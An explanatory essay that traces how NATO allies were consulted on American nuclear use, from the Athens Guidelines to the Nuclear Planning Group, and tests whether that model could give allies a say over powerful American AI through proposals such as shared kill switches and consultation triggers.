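# Allied Consultation on Nuclear Use and on Powerful AI: The Differences That Matter

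## How NATO allies were consulted about nuclear use

Nuclear consultation is the process by which a nuclear-armed state hears its allies' views on nuclear policy or on a proposed use of nuclear weapons. The best-known example is in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which the United States, Canada and ten European states founded in 1949 to defend one another, above all against the Soviet Union. Three members, the United States, Britain and France, have their own nuclear weapons. The rest have relied chiefly on American ones, and several have hosted American warheads, but only the president of the United States can authorise their use. From the 1950s onward, the allies pressed for a say before a president decided, and they won part of what they asked for. Their arrangement is a possible model for artificial intelligence (AI), since American companies build many of the most capable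 AI systems and allied governments may want a say over those too.

Nuclear consultation in NATO was voluntary from the start. Article 4 of the founding treaty provides for consultation whenever a member believes its security is under threat, and Article 5 leaves each member to answer an attack on another with "such action as it deems necessary". *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels, 2022), a history drawn from declassified papers, shows that neither article seems to limit the weapons a member may use or to oblige it to ask the others first.

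In NATO's first years, few people discussed consultation on nuclear use. Conventional (non-nuclear) forces in Western Europe were so weak that planners expected a Soviet attack to lead almost automatically to nuclear use, on American authority. According to NATO, the first American battlefield nuclear weapons reached Europe in September 1954. Two months later the allies adopted a strategy paper, MC 48, which treated the use of such weapons "from the outset" of a war as a military necessity. Senior officers had wanted a declaration of general alert to carry full authority to fire them. The final text dropped every mention of authority, leaving open who would decide.

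### Why allies wanted a say and Washington refused a veto

In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, announced a policy of retaliating "instantly by means and at places of our own choosing". Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, asked whom "our" covered and whether "instantly" left time to consult anyone. He responded with the slogan "No annihilation without consultation".

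The European members had the most to lose. In a secret memorandum to the new president, Richard Nixon, Secretary of State William Rogers wrote that weapons meant for European battlefields were "tactical" to Americans but "strategic" to Europeans (*The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue*, 1969). No allied study had yet shown how NATO could fire more than a small fraction of its European stockpile without destroying most of Europe.

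The same governments also feared that the Americans would not use nuclear weapons at all. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and its missiles would soon be able to reach American cities. Allies wondered whether a president would then risk those cities to defend Hamburg or Rome. Richard Breithut, a State Department official, described both fears in a 1958 memorandum about the British, which appears in the National Security Archive's *Consultation is Presidential Business* (2005), a collection of declassified documents. He wrote that Britain worried the United States "might not come to its defense in time" or might drag it into a war of American making. An ally with the first worry wants the power to start nuclear use, while one with the second wants the power to prevent it.

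American officials were willing to negotiate over giving allies a voice, meaning a right to be heard before a decision, but not a veto, meaning a power to stop it. They refused a veto partly because a president might have only minutes to respond to a surprise attack, especially one on the United States itself. The allies accepted that they would not be consulted in that case. American officials also wanted to preserve deterrence. A 1958 American policy paper called it "imperative not to weaken the deterrent" by letting it appear that the alliance, or any one member, could forbid the use of nuclear weapons.

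The argument is that Soviet leaders hold back because they expect NATO to use nuclear weapons if its conventional defence fails. If any one of fifteen governments can block that use, Soviet leaders need only hope that one of them will, out of fear or under pressure at home. If each government had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that all fifteen would agree is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent. Real governments would sway one another, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly a shared veto weakens a threat, even when every government sincerely means to carry it out.

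The Americans also worried about setting a precedent. In 1953 Dulles and President Dwight Eisenhower declined to renew even Harry Truman's private promise to consult the British, partly because they saw "no point in whetting the appetite of other NATO countries". When later presidents reached understandings with London, they insisted on secrecy so that other European members would not ask for the same, according to the National Security Archive.

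Europeans were divided about a veto, sometimes within a single government. A veto would have let them stop an American decision that harmed them, but it would also have made the American guarantee they depended on less believable. West Germany felt this conflict most strongly because it expected to be the battlefield. If NATO waited too long, its forces would be firing nuclear weapons at Soviet troops deep inside West Germany, so Bonn wanted a quick decision, which ruled out long talks among fifteen governments. Michaels found that West German officials accepted that giving several governments a veto would make deterrence less credible, and saw some advantage in leaving the authority in Washington. They still wanted to be heard before any decision that affected German territory. Some Danish officials in the mid-1950s were wary even of being consulted, because they would then share responsibility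 for the decision, and voters who learned that Denmark could influence the outcome would press the government to say no.

Several people proposed that the allies vote on nuclear use. In early 1962 NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, called for either weighted votes or a decision by a small group of states. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that all fifteen members set policy by consensus in peacetime and that five decide by majority in war. Under Knorr's rule, three states without nuclear weapons could have outvoted the United States and Britain on the use of American and British weapons. Kamp (2025) argues in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO* that such schemes never had a chance because no president or prime minister would share the power to decide. Plans for a jointly owned nuclear force met the same obstacle. Nobody could work out how the force would override an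 American refusal, and the allies had given up the idea by the mid-1960s.

### The Athens Guidelines

In Athens in May 1962, ministers from all the allies except France reached a more modest agreement on when consultation should precede a NATO decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement, known as the Athens Guidelines, distinguished three cases. The allies were to consult in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, where each ally has an ambassador, called a permanent representative.

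| Soviet action | What allies could expect before NATO used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack on NATO | Possibilities for consultation "extremely limited" |
| A large-scale conventional attack | Consultation "anticipated" |
| A smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold | A decision "subject to prior consultation" in the Council |

The commitment to consult was weaker for larger attacks, and it was firm only in the case that threatened allies least and left the most time to talk. Even then, it applied only "time and circumstances permitting", and the allies named nobody to judge whether there was time. In practice, whoever had to decide on using the weapons made that judgement. American officials also promised to consult the Council about nuclear use anywhere in the world, if time permitted.

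The Athens decisions also addressed the fear of abandonment. Harold Watkinson, the British defence minister, told the House of Commons that they gave the non-nuclear members greater assurance that they would play a full part in forming defence policy and that the nuclear weapons on which their defence depended would be available (Hansard, 1962). The public communiqué, reprinted in NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), announced special procedures for exchanging information about the role of nuclear weapons.

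The Guidelines included no procedure for wartime. Two months after the meeting, a Pentagon paper conceded that nobody had officially defined how the Council would reach a decision and called the process "obscure". General Maxwell Taylor, soon to be the senior American military officer, told President John F. Kennedy that the president would release the weapons to NATO's commander and that NATO's Council or governments would then direct their use. Taylor was treating release and use as separate decisions, while others took them to be one. General Lauris Norstad, who held the NATO command until the end of 1962, also thought the Council had the final word, but later hinted that he would have called the governments concerned one by one. When someone asked Norstad's successor, Lyman Lemnitzer, during a 1966 exercise what happened to the requests for nuclear weapons, Lemnitzer said he put them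 on the secretary general's desk.

### Peacetime planning: the Nuclear Planning Group

In May 1965, Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, proposed that a special committee of defense ministers study how allies could participate more in nuclear policy. The committee's work led to the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), which allied ministers founded in December 1966. By then the allies had shifted their focus from joint ownership of nuclear weapons to consultation.

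Seven defence ministers attended the Nuclear Planning Group's first meeting, in Washington in April 1967. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany held permanent seats, while other eligible allies took one-year turns in the remaining three. A larger body, the Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee, was open to every ally and met once a year until 1973 to approve the group's proposals. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, the allies ended the rotation in 1979 and opened the group to all eligible members.

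Ministers used the group to work through hard cases long before a crisis, and this could change a government's position. They studied whether NATO should ever be the first to use nuclear weapons and concluded that first use was "not necessarily in NATO's interest", but they would not renounce the option publicly because they thought that would weaken deterrence. They also examined atomic demolition munitions, small nuclear charges for blocking mountain passes and other invasion routes. Some allied governments and many officers liked these weapons because NATO would set them off only on its own territory, which made their defensive purpose clear. Rogers reported that the West Germans had become less keen on these weapons by 1969, after looking at the destruction they would cause in Germany.

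The NPG dealt with peacetime policy, and Michaels found that it was not expected to play a substantive role in war. Allies were to consult in wartime through the North Atlantic Council or, after France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, through the Defence Planning Committee, where the remaining allies met without France. The NPG's charter did include "procedures for the use of nuclear weapons", so its members could debate the rules for wartime consultation.

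### The 1968 questionnaire and "special weight"

Those rules became more urgent in 1967, when NATO replaced the threat of massive retaliation with "flexible response". Under the new strategy, NATO would meet an attack with conventional forces first and, if they failed, use a small number of nuclear weapons. A limited strike was the case where allies might have time to talk, and where it mattered greatly whose territory the weapons fell on.

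In April 1967 West Germany asked for host countries to have a "special influence" on decisions to use nuclear weapons. A year later the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected. These were countries on or from whose territory NATO would use the weapons, countries that supplied the warheads, and countries that supplied or manned the aircraft, missiles or guns that would deliver them. This gave West Germany a stronger claim to be heard than an ally far from the front, and it did the same for the United States, which supplied most of the warheads. The allies did not specify when an affected country's objection would prevail, and no country had a formal veto, even over nuclear use on its own territory. Norway had asked in 1960 that NATO use no nuclear weapons there without its approval, but Norstad promised only that commanders would obtain approval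 "to the maximum practicable extent".

In the summer of 1968 Manlio Brosio, NATO's secretary general, had his staff send the member governments a questionnaire. They asked who would make the ultimate decision and who could start a consultation. They also asked whether allies should try to agree on the timing, place, type and number of weapons, and whether the nuclear power would tell the Council its final decision. Smaller members saw a chance to have more say. All the allies replied except the United States, which deliberately did not.

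The permanent representatives of the NPG countries met to compare the replies on 17 December 1968. Apart from the Americans, they largely agreed that governments should be able to state their views in the Council or the Defence Planning Committee on any proposed use of nuclear weapons, and that the secretary general should convey those views to the nuclear powers. They did not limit the nuclear power's right to decide, and they did not make unanimity a goal. A British and Canadian suggestion went much further and would have let the Council or the committee block the use of nuclear weapons even after a president had authorised it. American officials objected that the enemy could then hope to "slow up or paralyze" NATO by destroying a single channel of consultation.

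Rogers explained to Nixon why the smaller allies kept pressing to be consulted. They wanted to be sure of being heard on decisions that affected them, and they needed something concrete to show their parliaments and voters. Parts of NATO itself, such as the secretary general and the military staffs, also stood to gain from a defined role. But Rogers argued that the United States should not commit itself to consulting only in the Council, because a communications breakdown could keep the Council from functioning in a crisis.

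In February 1969, Brosio asked Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, for a plausible procedure, fixed in advance, that would show the smallest countries they would have a chance to be heard. Laird replied that detailed procedures would bring constraints and preconditions that could paralyse the person who had to decide. The Soviets might then doubt NATO's ability to act and be tempted to test it. Laird was applying the deterrence argument to procedure as well as to vetoes. In his view, even a fixed right to speak could do harm if an enemy could see it as a way to cause delay.

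The American line softened somewhat during that year. In July Nixon approved Laird's proposed change to the American position on how commanders should request nuclear weapons. The White House's *Your Memorandum on NATO Consultation for Release of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) told Laird to avoid any "peremptory rejection" of further discussion. In December NATO's defence ministers adopted guidelines on consultation procedure and political guidelines on the use of nuclear weapons, as a British minister confirmed to the House of Lords in Hansard's *NATO forces and nuclear weapons*.

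The allies had not gained a share in the decision. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, told a meeting of permanent representatives in May 1974 that trying to develop a collective view on nuclear use "could impede the process", and that reaching one was not an objective of consultation. (Michaels describes Rumsfeld as defense secretary, but he first took that post in 1975.) In other words, each ally could address the president, but the allies were not supposed to form a common position that a president would find awkward to refuse.

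### The path of a request

Nuclear release is the political authorisation that lets a military commander use nuclear weapons. By the early 1980s, officials could describe the route a request for release was meant to take. Suppose Soviet-led forces are breaking through in central Germany and a commander at the front can no longer hold them back.

The commander's request goes up to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the American general in charge of NATO's forces there. General Bernard Rogers, who held that post in 1982, told American senators that political leaders would receive three messages: an early notification to get them thinking about the question, a warning that a request was coming soon, and then the request itself. The government of a country under attack could also start the process.

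The general then sends the request simultaneously to NATO headquarters, every ally's defence ministry, and the two nuclear powers in NATO's military structure, the United States and Britain. At headquarters, the permanent representatives meet in the Council or the Defence Planning Committee. They ask their capitals for instructions, because ambassadors cannot commit their governments on such a matter alone. Meanwhile, the British prime minister speaks directly with the American president and the West German chancellor, under separate agreements between those governments.

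Each government states its view on the proposed strike, and the secretary general passes these views to Washington and London. The allies do not vote, but the views of those most directly affected carry special weight. NATO's Military Committee, made up of senior officers from the member states, may advise, but only as a set of national positions, because the allies did not want another layer of bureaucracy between the commanders and the politicians.

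The president decides or, for British weapons, the prime minister does. The nuclear power then informs the commander who made the request, the allied governments and the Council. The exchange could take many hours, and how long it would take in war is a separate question.

Official accounts of this route differ in some details. In a British government paper of 1983, the request goes to the member governments and to the Council. In an American Senate committee report of 1985, it reaches the governments through the Council or the Defence Planning Committee. The British paper says that allied views would reach the nuclear powers "if time permitted". The Senate report goes further, concluding from the Athens caveat that consultation "is not mandatory" and that the chain of command does not require it before nuclear release. The rules therefore allowed a president to decide on the general's request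 without any of the steps in between.

American officials had kept this freedom in mind for years. In 1969 they discussed letting the Supreme Commander sound out Washington informally, without the other allies learning that he was considering using nuclear weapons. They also noted that they did not have to consult NATO about a formal request until the United States had tentatively decided to grant it.

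Two other arrangements could change who had to act. Under a dual key, a weapon can be fired only if two governments both act, so an ally can block its use. Under pre-delegation, a subordinate receives authority in advance to act in stated circumstances without asking again. In 1957, for example, Eisenhower allowed senior American commanders to retaliate against a nuclear attack on the United States if nobody could reach the president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

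NATO never had to use the consultation procedure in war, and its exercises seldom involved the ministers who would have made the decision. Michaels writes that consultation in NATO was "notable by its absence" during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, five months after Athens. In 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to consult each other urgently whenever nuclear war threatened. American officials had discussed the text with the British but not with all their other allies, some of whom concluded that Moscow now ranked above them. Neither episode tested the procedure directly, since neither involved a request to use nuclear weapons in Europe, but both show that a president could readily leave most allies out when secrecy or speed seemed to require it.

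### The Nuclear Planning Group today

Every NATO member except France now belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), which usually meets at the level of defence ministers and decides by consensus. A Staff Group drawn from the national delegations prepares its work. A High Level Group of senior officials from the capitals, chaired by an American, advises it on policy, planning and the safety of the weapons. NATO has broadened its description of the NPG's role since the Cold War and now calls it the forum for consultation and decision-making "in peacetime, crisis and conflict". According to the same account, the allies have political control over all aspects of NATO's nuclear deterrence, while the United States has "absolute control and custody" of its weapons in Europe. The allies can therefore decide together on policy and exercises, but the US president keeps the decision to fire. How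 consultation would work in a war is less clear than it was in the 1980s. NATO ended its standing nuclear plans after the Cold War, and Kamp argued in November 2025 that it had no agreed nuclear strategy to replace them. The alliance's most recent public review of nuclear policy, from 2012, contains no rules for consulting allies on nuclear use.

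## The argument for the nuclear model and what would refute it

The case for adapting NATO's arrangement to AI rests on three premises:

1. One state holds a capability that could decide its allies' fate.
2. The allies cannot match that capability.
3. Nuclear consultation once eased the same problem.

The conclusion is that consultation could ease it again. The lead state is the one where companies build the most capable AI systems and whose law governs them, currently the United States. The capability is either a frontier model, which is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, or a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

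### How far the premises hold

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can decide who uses frontier models, when it put export controls on Fable and Mythos, two Anthropic models. It lifted the controls on 30 June, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' mixed reactions to how suddenly Washington cut off access. Within a week of the cutoff, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted. The dispute was still an issue at NATO's Ankara summit that July, where European allies wanted access to the models best able to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks (The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*).

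An ally without those models has to defend its networks with weaker tools. This is a serious problem, but it does not mean that the ally's fate is decided elsewhere. Supporters of the first premise rely on a forecast for that larger claim. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects American companies to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in American data centres and under American jurisdiction. In its illustrative scenario, the United States eventually produces 99 per cent of the world's output. NATO's members did not have to rely on a forecast in the 1950s, because they had seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima.

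The second premise has wide support. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers, such as the larger European states, cannot match the United States or China across the whole range of chips, data centres and models, and should not seek self-sufficiency. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that a country wanting real independence must compete at the frontier, and calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". But he accepts that middle powers have tried for years without getting close. He adds that rich American firms are struggling too, and one of them, xAI, now rents computing power to Anthropic.

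This premise was only partly true even in the nuclear case. Britain and France built their own weapons, but the other allies still depended on Washington and wanted a say. If one ally built a frontier model of its own, the rest would be in much the same position as before.

The third premise depends on what "eased" means. Consultation let the allies express their views but not veto a decision, and no war ever tested it. It did give them an alternative to owning nuclear weapons jointly, and the alliance held together while one member kept the final decision. To reach the conclusion, a supporter also has to assume that whatever made consultation workable for nuclear weapons is present for AI. Most objections to the nuclear model are objections to that assumption.

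### What current proposals would give allies

Several people have proposed ways for allies to take part in American AI, and their proposals differ mainly in how much power the allies would get.

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) propose a small coalition of allies, growing out of the British and American AI Safety Institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models. Its members would study what hostile states could do with the most advanced AI and develop defences. The proposal does not give allies a say over how the United States uses its own systems. Zelikow and colleagues draw a lesson about whom to admit to the coalition from the allied debate over sharing nuclear know-how between 1942 and 1963, in which Eisenhower moved towards more sharing and Kennedy retreated from it. They also think that past arms control is a poor template, partly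 because companies still control the capabilities, and they call it "premature and unwise" to copy atomic energy arrangements that formally divide countries into haves and have-nots.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further and would give allies a voice. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.) He proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies form a partnership to pay jointly for the computing clusters that train frontier models. He expects the costs to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. His main precedent is the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme behind the F-35 aircraft. Allies joined it at one of three tiers according to what they paid, and their tier affected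 how much technology they received and when they got their aircraft.

Belfield finds that letting the partners decide by consensus, by majority or by votes weighted by money would risk deadlock or the US being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the US government would decide and the other partners would be "notified or consulted". Those partners could still raise concerns throughout and leave if Washington ignored them, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit.

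This is close to what American officials offered NATO, but allies' threat to leave might give them more leverage over AI. A European ally could close its bases to American nuclear weapons, but the United States could still make them. For advanced chips, the United States now depends on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Belfield doubts that the threat is fully credible, though, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

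In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a single project with a monopoly on building AGI, in which allies would have votes. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be based on ownership. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale, though companies that bought shares would get no vote.

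The United States could settle most questions alone under this plan, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions include deploying a model, which means putting it to real work, and any release of its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. With nine founders, any four could stop a deployment that the United States wanted. The United States could also stop any major decision, because everyone else together would hold 48 per cent. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision.

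MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States breaks the agreement. Half the data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. If the technology allows, each founding state would also hold one part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of those states.

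In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a reposting of the same plan, MacAskill (2026) concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the kill switches. He has also become more hesitant about having such a project at all, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems safe.

None of these proposals takes the NPG as its model. Belfield's closest precedent is a fighter aircraft, and MacAskill's is Intelsat, an international consortium that ran communications satellites. Intelsat was a commercial venture from the start, so it is a closer match for AI in that respect. But according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, it lost ground to competitors and passed into private ownership in 2001. The comparison between the NPG and allied consultation on AI is therefore inferred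 from the similarity of the two problems, and its supporters have no worked-out plan to cite.

Allied governments have mostly been asking for access instead. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI gave NATO its most advanced AI for cybersecurity, and that during an exercise NATO staff built AI agents with the company's help. These agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

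Access to powerful AI addresses the Cold War allies' fear of abandonment, but not their fear that Washington would use its power in a way that harmed them. Access also leaves the same few people making the rules. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that when governments treat access as a security matter, most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little influence over the result.

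### What researchers have used the nuclear analogy for

Many researchers have compared AI with nuclear technology, though seldom with alliances in mind. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that make the comparison. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up their reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that did not engage with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular military uses of AI.

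The same differences between AI and nuclear weapons appear often in the work she reviewed. AI is software, while nuclear weapons are physical objects. AI is improving at unprecedented speed, private industry leads its development, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. Governments also lack the agreement about the dangers of AI that they had about the bomb after Hiroshima.

Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can still be useful, because researchers use it for purposes that do not depend on close similarity. Some borrow concepts, as in a proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. It adapts mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return. Others look for warnings in cases such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international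 control. The Soviet Union rejected it as a way to preserve American dominance. Such proposals also give later writers a precedent for suggesting something equally ambitious.

This helps the argument for consultation less than it might seem to. Hatz selected works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it is unsurprising that they contain some. She also distinguishes these looser uses from copying a policy directly, which requires close similarity, and the argument for consultation is a proposal to copy a policy. She sorts the literature into four subjects, and alliance consultation is not one of them. Her example search terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but nothing about NATO, so she may have missed work on alliance consultation.

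The AI Frontiers essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (June 2025) takes the opposite view, rejecting the nuclear framework on three grounds.

The first difference is that people use AI in almost every sector, whereas nuclear technology has one overriding strategic application, and even nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. The second is that AI has no scarce input comparable to the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for a bomb, which governments can guard. The nearest equivalent is the advanced chip, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them into China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The third is that AI's strategic value is a matter of degree. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes how others treat it. With AI, the advantage depends on the quality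 of the system, and a slightly weaker model is still valuable. The essay allows that superintelligence might be an exception, if whoever built it first gained a lasting lead.

The target of the essay is non-proliferation, the effort to stop others from acquiring a technology. NATO's consultation had a different purpose, which was to reconcile allies to a capability that they were not going to own. The three grounds therefore have to be applied afresh:

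- If AI's value is graduated, the first premise is weaker, since an ally a few months behind is not at anyone's mercy.
- The lack of a scarce input weakens the second premise, though the events of June 2026 showed that Washington can keep allies away from the best models while American companies alone hold the weights.
- Breadth of use leaves all three premises standing, but it makes it harder to say what the allies should be consulted about.

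### A test for the differences

Counting the differences between AI and nuclear weapons does not show whether the nuclear model has failed. Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities and ten differences in *AI and the A-bomb*. They judge the differences more important, but the reader still has to decide which ones matter for a given purpose. For example, the fact that AI is software and a warhead is a physical object matters a great deal to whether a second key can prevent use, but not to whether a prime minister can telephone a president.

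A difference therefore matters only if it removes a condition that a particular mechanism needs. NATO's mechanisms relied, in various combinations, on five conditions.

Both sides have to be able to recognise the event that makes consultation due. For NATO, that event was a commander's request for nuclear release. AI systems are in use all the time, so there may be no comparable event.

The nuclear model requires one person or office that can settle the matter, so that allies know whom to address and can rely on the answer. The president had that role for American nuclear weapons, but with AI a company may make the decision.

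*No commercial stake.* The people who decide or advise should not gain or lose money from the decision. American firms made money from building missiles and nobody made money from firing them, whereas AI companies make money when customers use their models.

*Secure custody.* The capability has to stay with whoever is supposed to control it. American forces guarded American warheads in Europe, but model weights are a file that a thief can copy.

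Consultation requires enough time between the event and the action for allies to speak and for the decision-maker to listen. AI systems may act too fast for that.

NATO met some of these conditions imperfectly. The Athens Guidelines acknowledged that a Soviet nuclear attack would leave hardly any time to consult, and Britain controlled its own weapons, so more than one government could decide to use nuclear weapons. Asking more of AI than NATO managed would be unfair, so a condition counts as unmet only when AI falls clearly short of the nuclear case.

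A missing condition may also have a substitute. Klyman and Piliero contrast AI with nuclear technology, where they see hard lines between peaceful and military use. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes that the technology itself sets such lines. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where the line was, and that governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. If she is right, allies might create a recognisable event for AI by agreeing on what counts as one.

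The table lists the mechanisms to test, which come from NATO's history and the current proposals. The first five let allies express their views or help those views influence a decision, and the last four would let allies block one.

| Mechanism | Precedent or proposal | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing policy group | The NPG | Single decider; no commercial stake |
| Regular exchange of information | The procedures announced at Athens in 1962 | No commercial stake |
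| Consultation before a particular decision | The Athens Guidelines and "special weight" | Recognisable event; single decider; enough time |
| Rules agreed in advance, with pre-delegation | Eisenhower's 1957 authority to commanders | Recognisable event; single decider |
| Withdrawal of support | France's departure from the military command in 1966; exit in Belfield | No commercial stake |
| Dual key | Weapons that fire only if two governments act | Recognisable event; secure custody; enough time |
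| Host-state consent | Norway's request of 1960 | Recognisable event; secure custody; enough time |
| Binding vote | Klaus Knorr's majority rule of 1963; the two-thirds rule in Forethought | Recognisable event; single decider; secure custody; enough time |
| Shared kill switch | The project data centres in Forethought | Secure custody; enough time |

A standing group can work without an event or a deadline, because ministers discuss policy over months. It needs someone present who can carry out what the group agrees, and its members will share less if what they disclose could help a competitor. An ally that withdraws support has to be able to bear the consequences, which is harder when its own companies profit from the relationship. A kill switch requires no agreement about when to consult, since an ally can use it at any point, but it achieves nothing if another copy of the model is running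 elsewhere.

To refute the nuclear model for one of these mechanisms, a critic must show that AI removes a condition the mechanism needs and that no practical substitute exists. To refute the model altogether, the critic must show this for every mechanism or show that one of the premises is false.

Nuclear consultation was weak and never bound the president, so critics cannot treat the lack of a binding commitment on AI as evidence that the nuclear model has broken down. An AI arrangement that left the United States free to overrule its allies would be no worse than the original in that respect. The same history limits what supporters can promise, because the NPG's studies of atomic demolition munitions changed the West German government's mind, not the American government's.

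## Continuous use instead of a rare, single decision

Nuclear use is an act that everyone involved can recognise. A commander asks for nuclear release, and a president grants or refuses it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. But a deployed AI model may run millions of times a day for customers, officials and agents, and nearly all of those uses are trivial individually. Allies usually care about the combined work, such as a year of intelligence analysis or several months of searching for software flaws, and nobody decides on all of that work on any particular day.

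An important use of powerful AI may look ordinary to the user, who then has no reason to tell a superior, let alone a foreign government. This is a bigger problem for consultation than the frequency of use, because allies could meet more often if every important use stood out.

Continuous use affects whether there is any moment when an ally can usefully give its views. Graduated strategic value, the point that AI's worth is a matter of degree, is a separate issue that affects how much an ally loses by having a weaker system. The two do not always go together. The size of an army is also a matter of degree, but a government orders an invasion on a particular day.

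An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes a similar problem between rivals. After the first Soviet nuclear test, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive debris on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result. According to the essay, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, which people may recognise only gradually. Allies have an advantage over rivals because American officials can tell them what American companies have built. But those officials first have to know this, and then agree with the allies on what is worth reporting.

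### What event could trigger consultation

Six events in the life of a model might take the place of the commander's request.

The start of training comes early enough for allies to influence almost everything that follows. The company knows the date, because it has to reserve a great deal of computing power. But nobody knows then exactly what the model will be able to do, so allies could discuss whether to build it and how to guard it, but not much about how to use it. Companies also keep training a model after the first long run, and a dangerous ability may emerge during later training that nobody reported as a new start.

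A company's first internal use of a new model may matter more than anything the public sees. The company can use the model for its own research before any customer has it, and outsiders would not notice. Engineers also try out unfinished versions during training, so somebody would have to define "first use", perhaps as the first time staff rely on the model for real work. Allies would then depend on the company to report when that happened.

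Model release is the easiest of the six to recognise. It has a date and a name, and officials can test a finished model instead of arguing about a forecast. Its weakness is breadth, because a government that does not object to a release has in effect accepted every use the company's terms permit, including uses nobody has thought of yet.

A change in who has access can be just as visible. Allies noticed when Washington cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026. Earlier that year the imaging firm Planet Labs announced that, at the White House's request, it would indefinitely withhold satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone. Other changes are easy to hide. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a provider slows its service, quietly lowers a model's accuracy or substitutes an older version. A foreign customer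 might mistake any of these for a technical fault. Gupta wants contracts to require providers to disclose material changes in a model's capability or accuracy, which would create a recognisable event where none exists now.

A new military use comes closest to the nuclear case, since a government makes the decision and lives may depend on it. But it can be hard to tell when a use is new. An officer who has been using a model to summarise reports can ask the same model, on the same network, which targets to strike first, without new software and perhaps without an order from a superior.

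The last candidate is a single action by an AI agent, such as sending a message or changing a file. Each action is well defined because computers can log it precisely, but there are far too many for allies to consult on each one, and the few that matter often look important only afterwards.

### How many cases a committee could handle

A result from the theory of queues, Little's law, gives a rough idea of the workload:

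average number of cases pending = arrivals per unit of time × average time each case takes

The law holds no matter how irregularly cases arrive or what order the committee takes them in, as long as it finishes cases, over the long run, as fast as they arrive. The inputs in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Event | Arrivals | Time for each | Average number pending |
|---|---|---|---|
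| Model release | 12 a year | 30 days | 12 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 1 |
| New category of military use | 24 a year | 30 days | 24 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 2 |
| Change in access | 1,000 a year | 7 days | 1,000 × 7 ÷ 365, or about 19 |
| Single agent action | 1 million a day | 1 minute | 1,000,000 ÷ 1,440, or about 694 |

Ambassadors with a small staff could keep up with one or two open cases. Nineteen would need a permanent office, and each government would have to form a view on about four new cases every working day. This workload is more like a licensing agency's than a council of allies'. No committee could keep up with agent actions. Even if each review took one minute, which is too short for anyone to read the background, almost 700 actions would be awaiting a decision at any moment.

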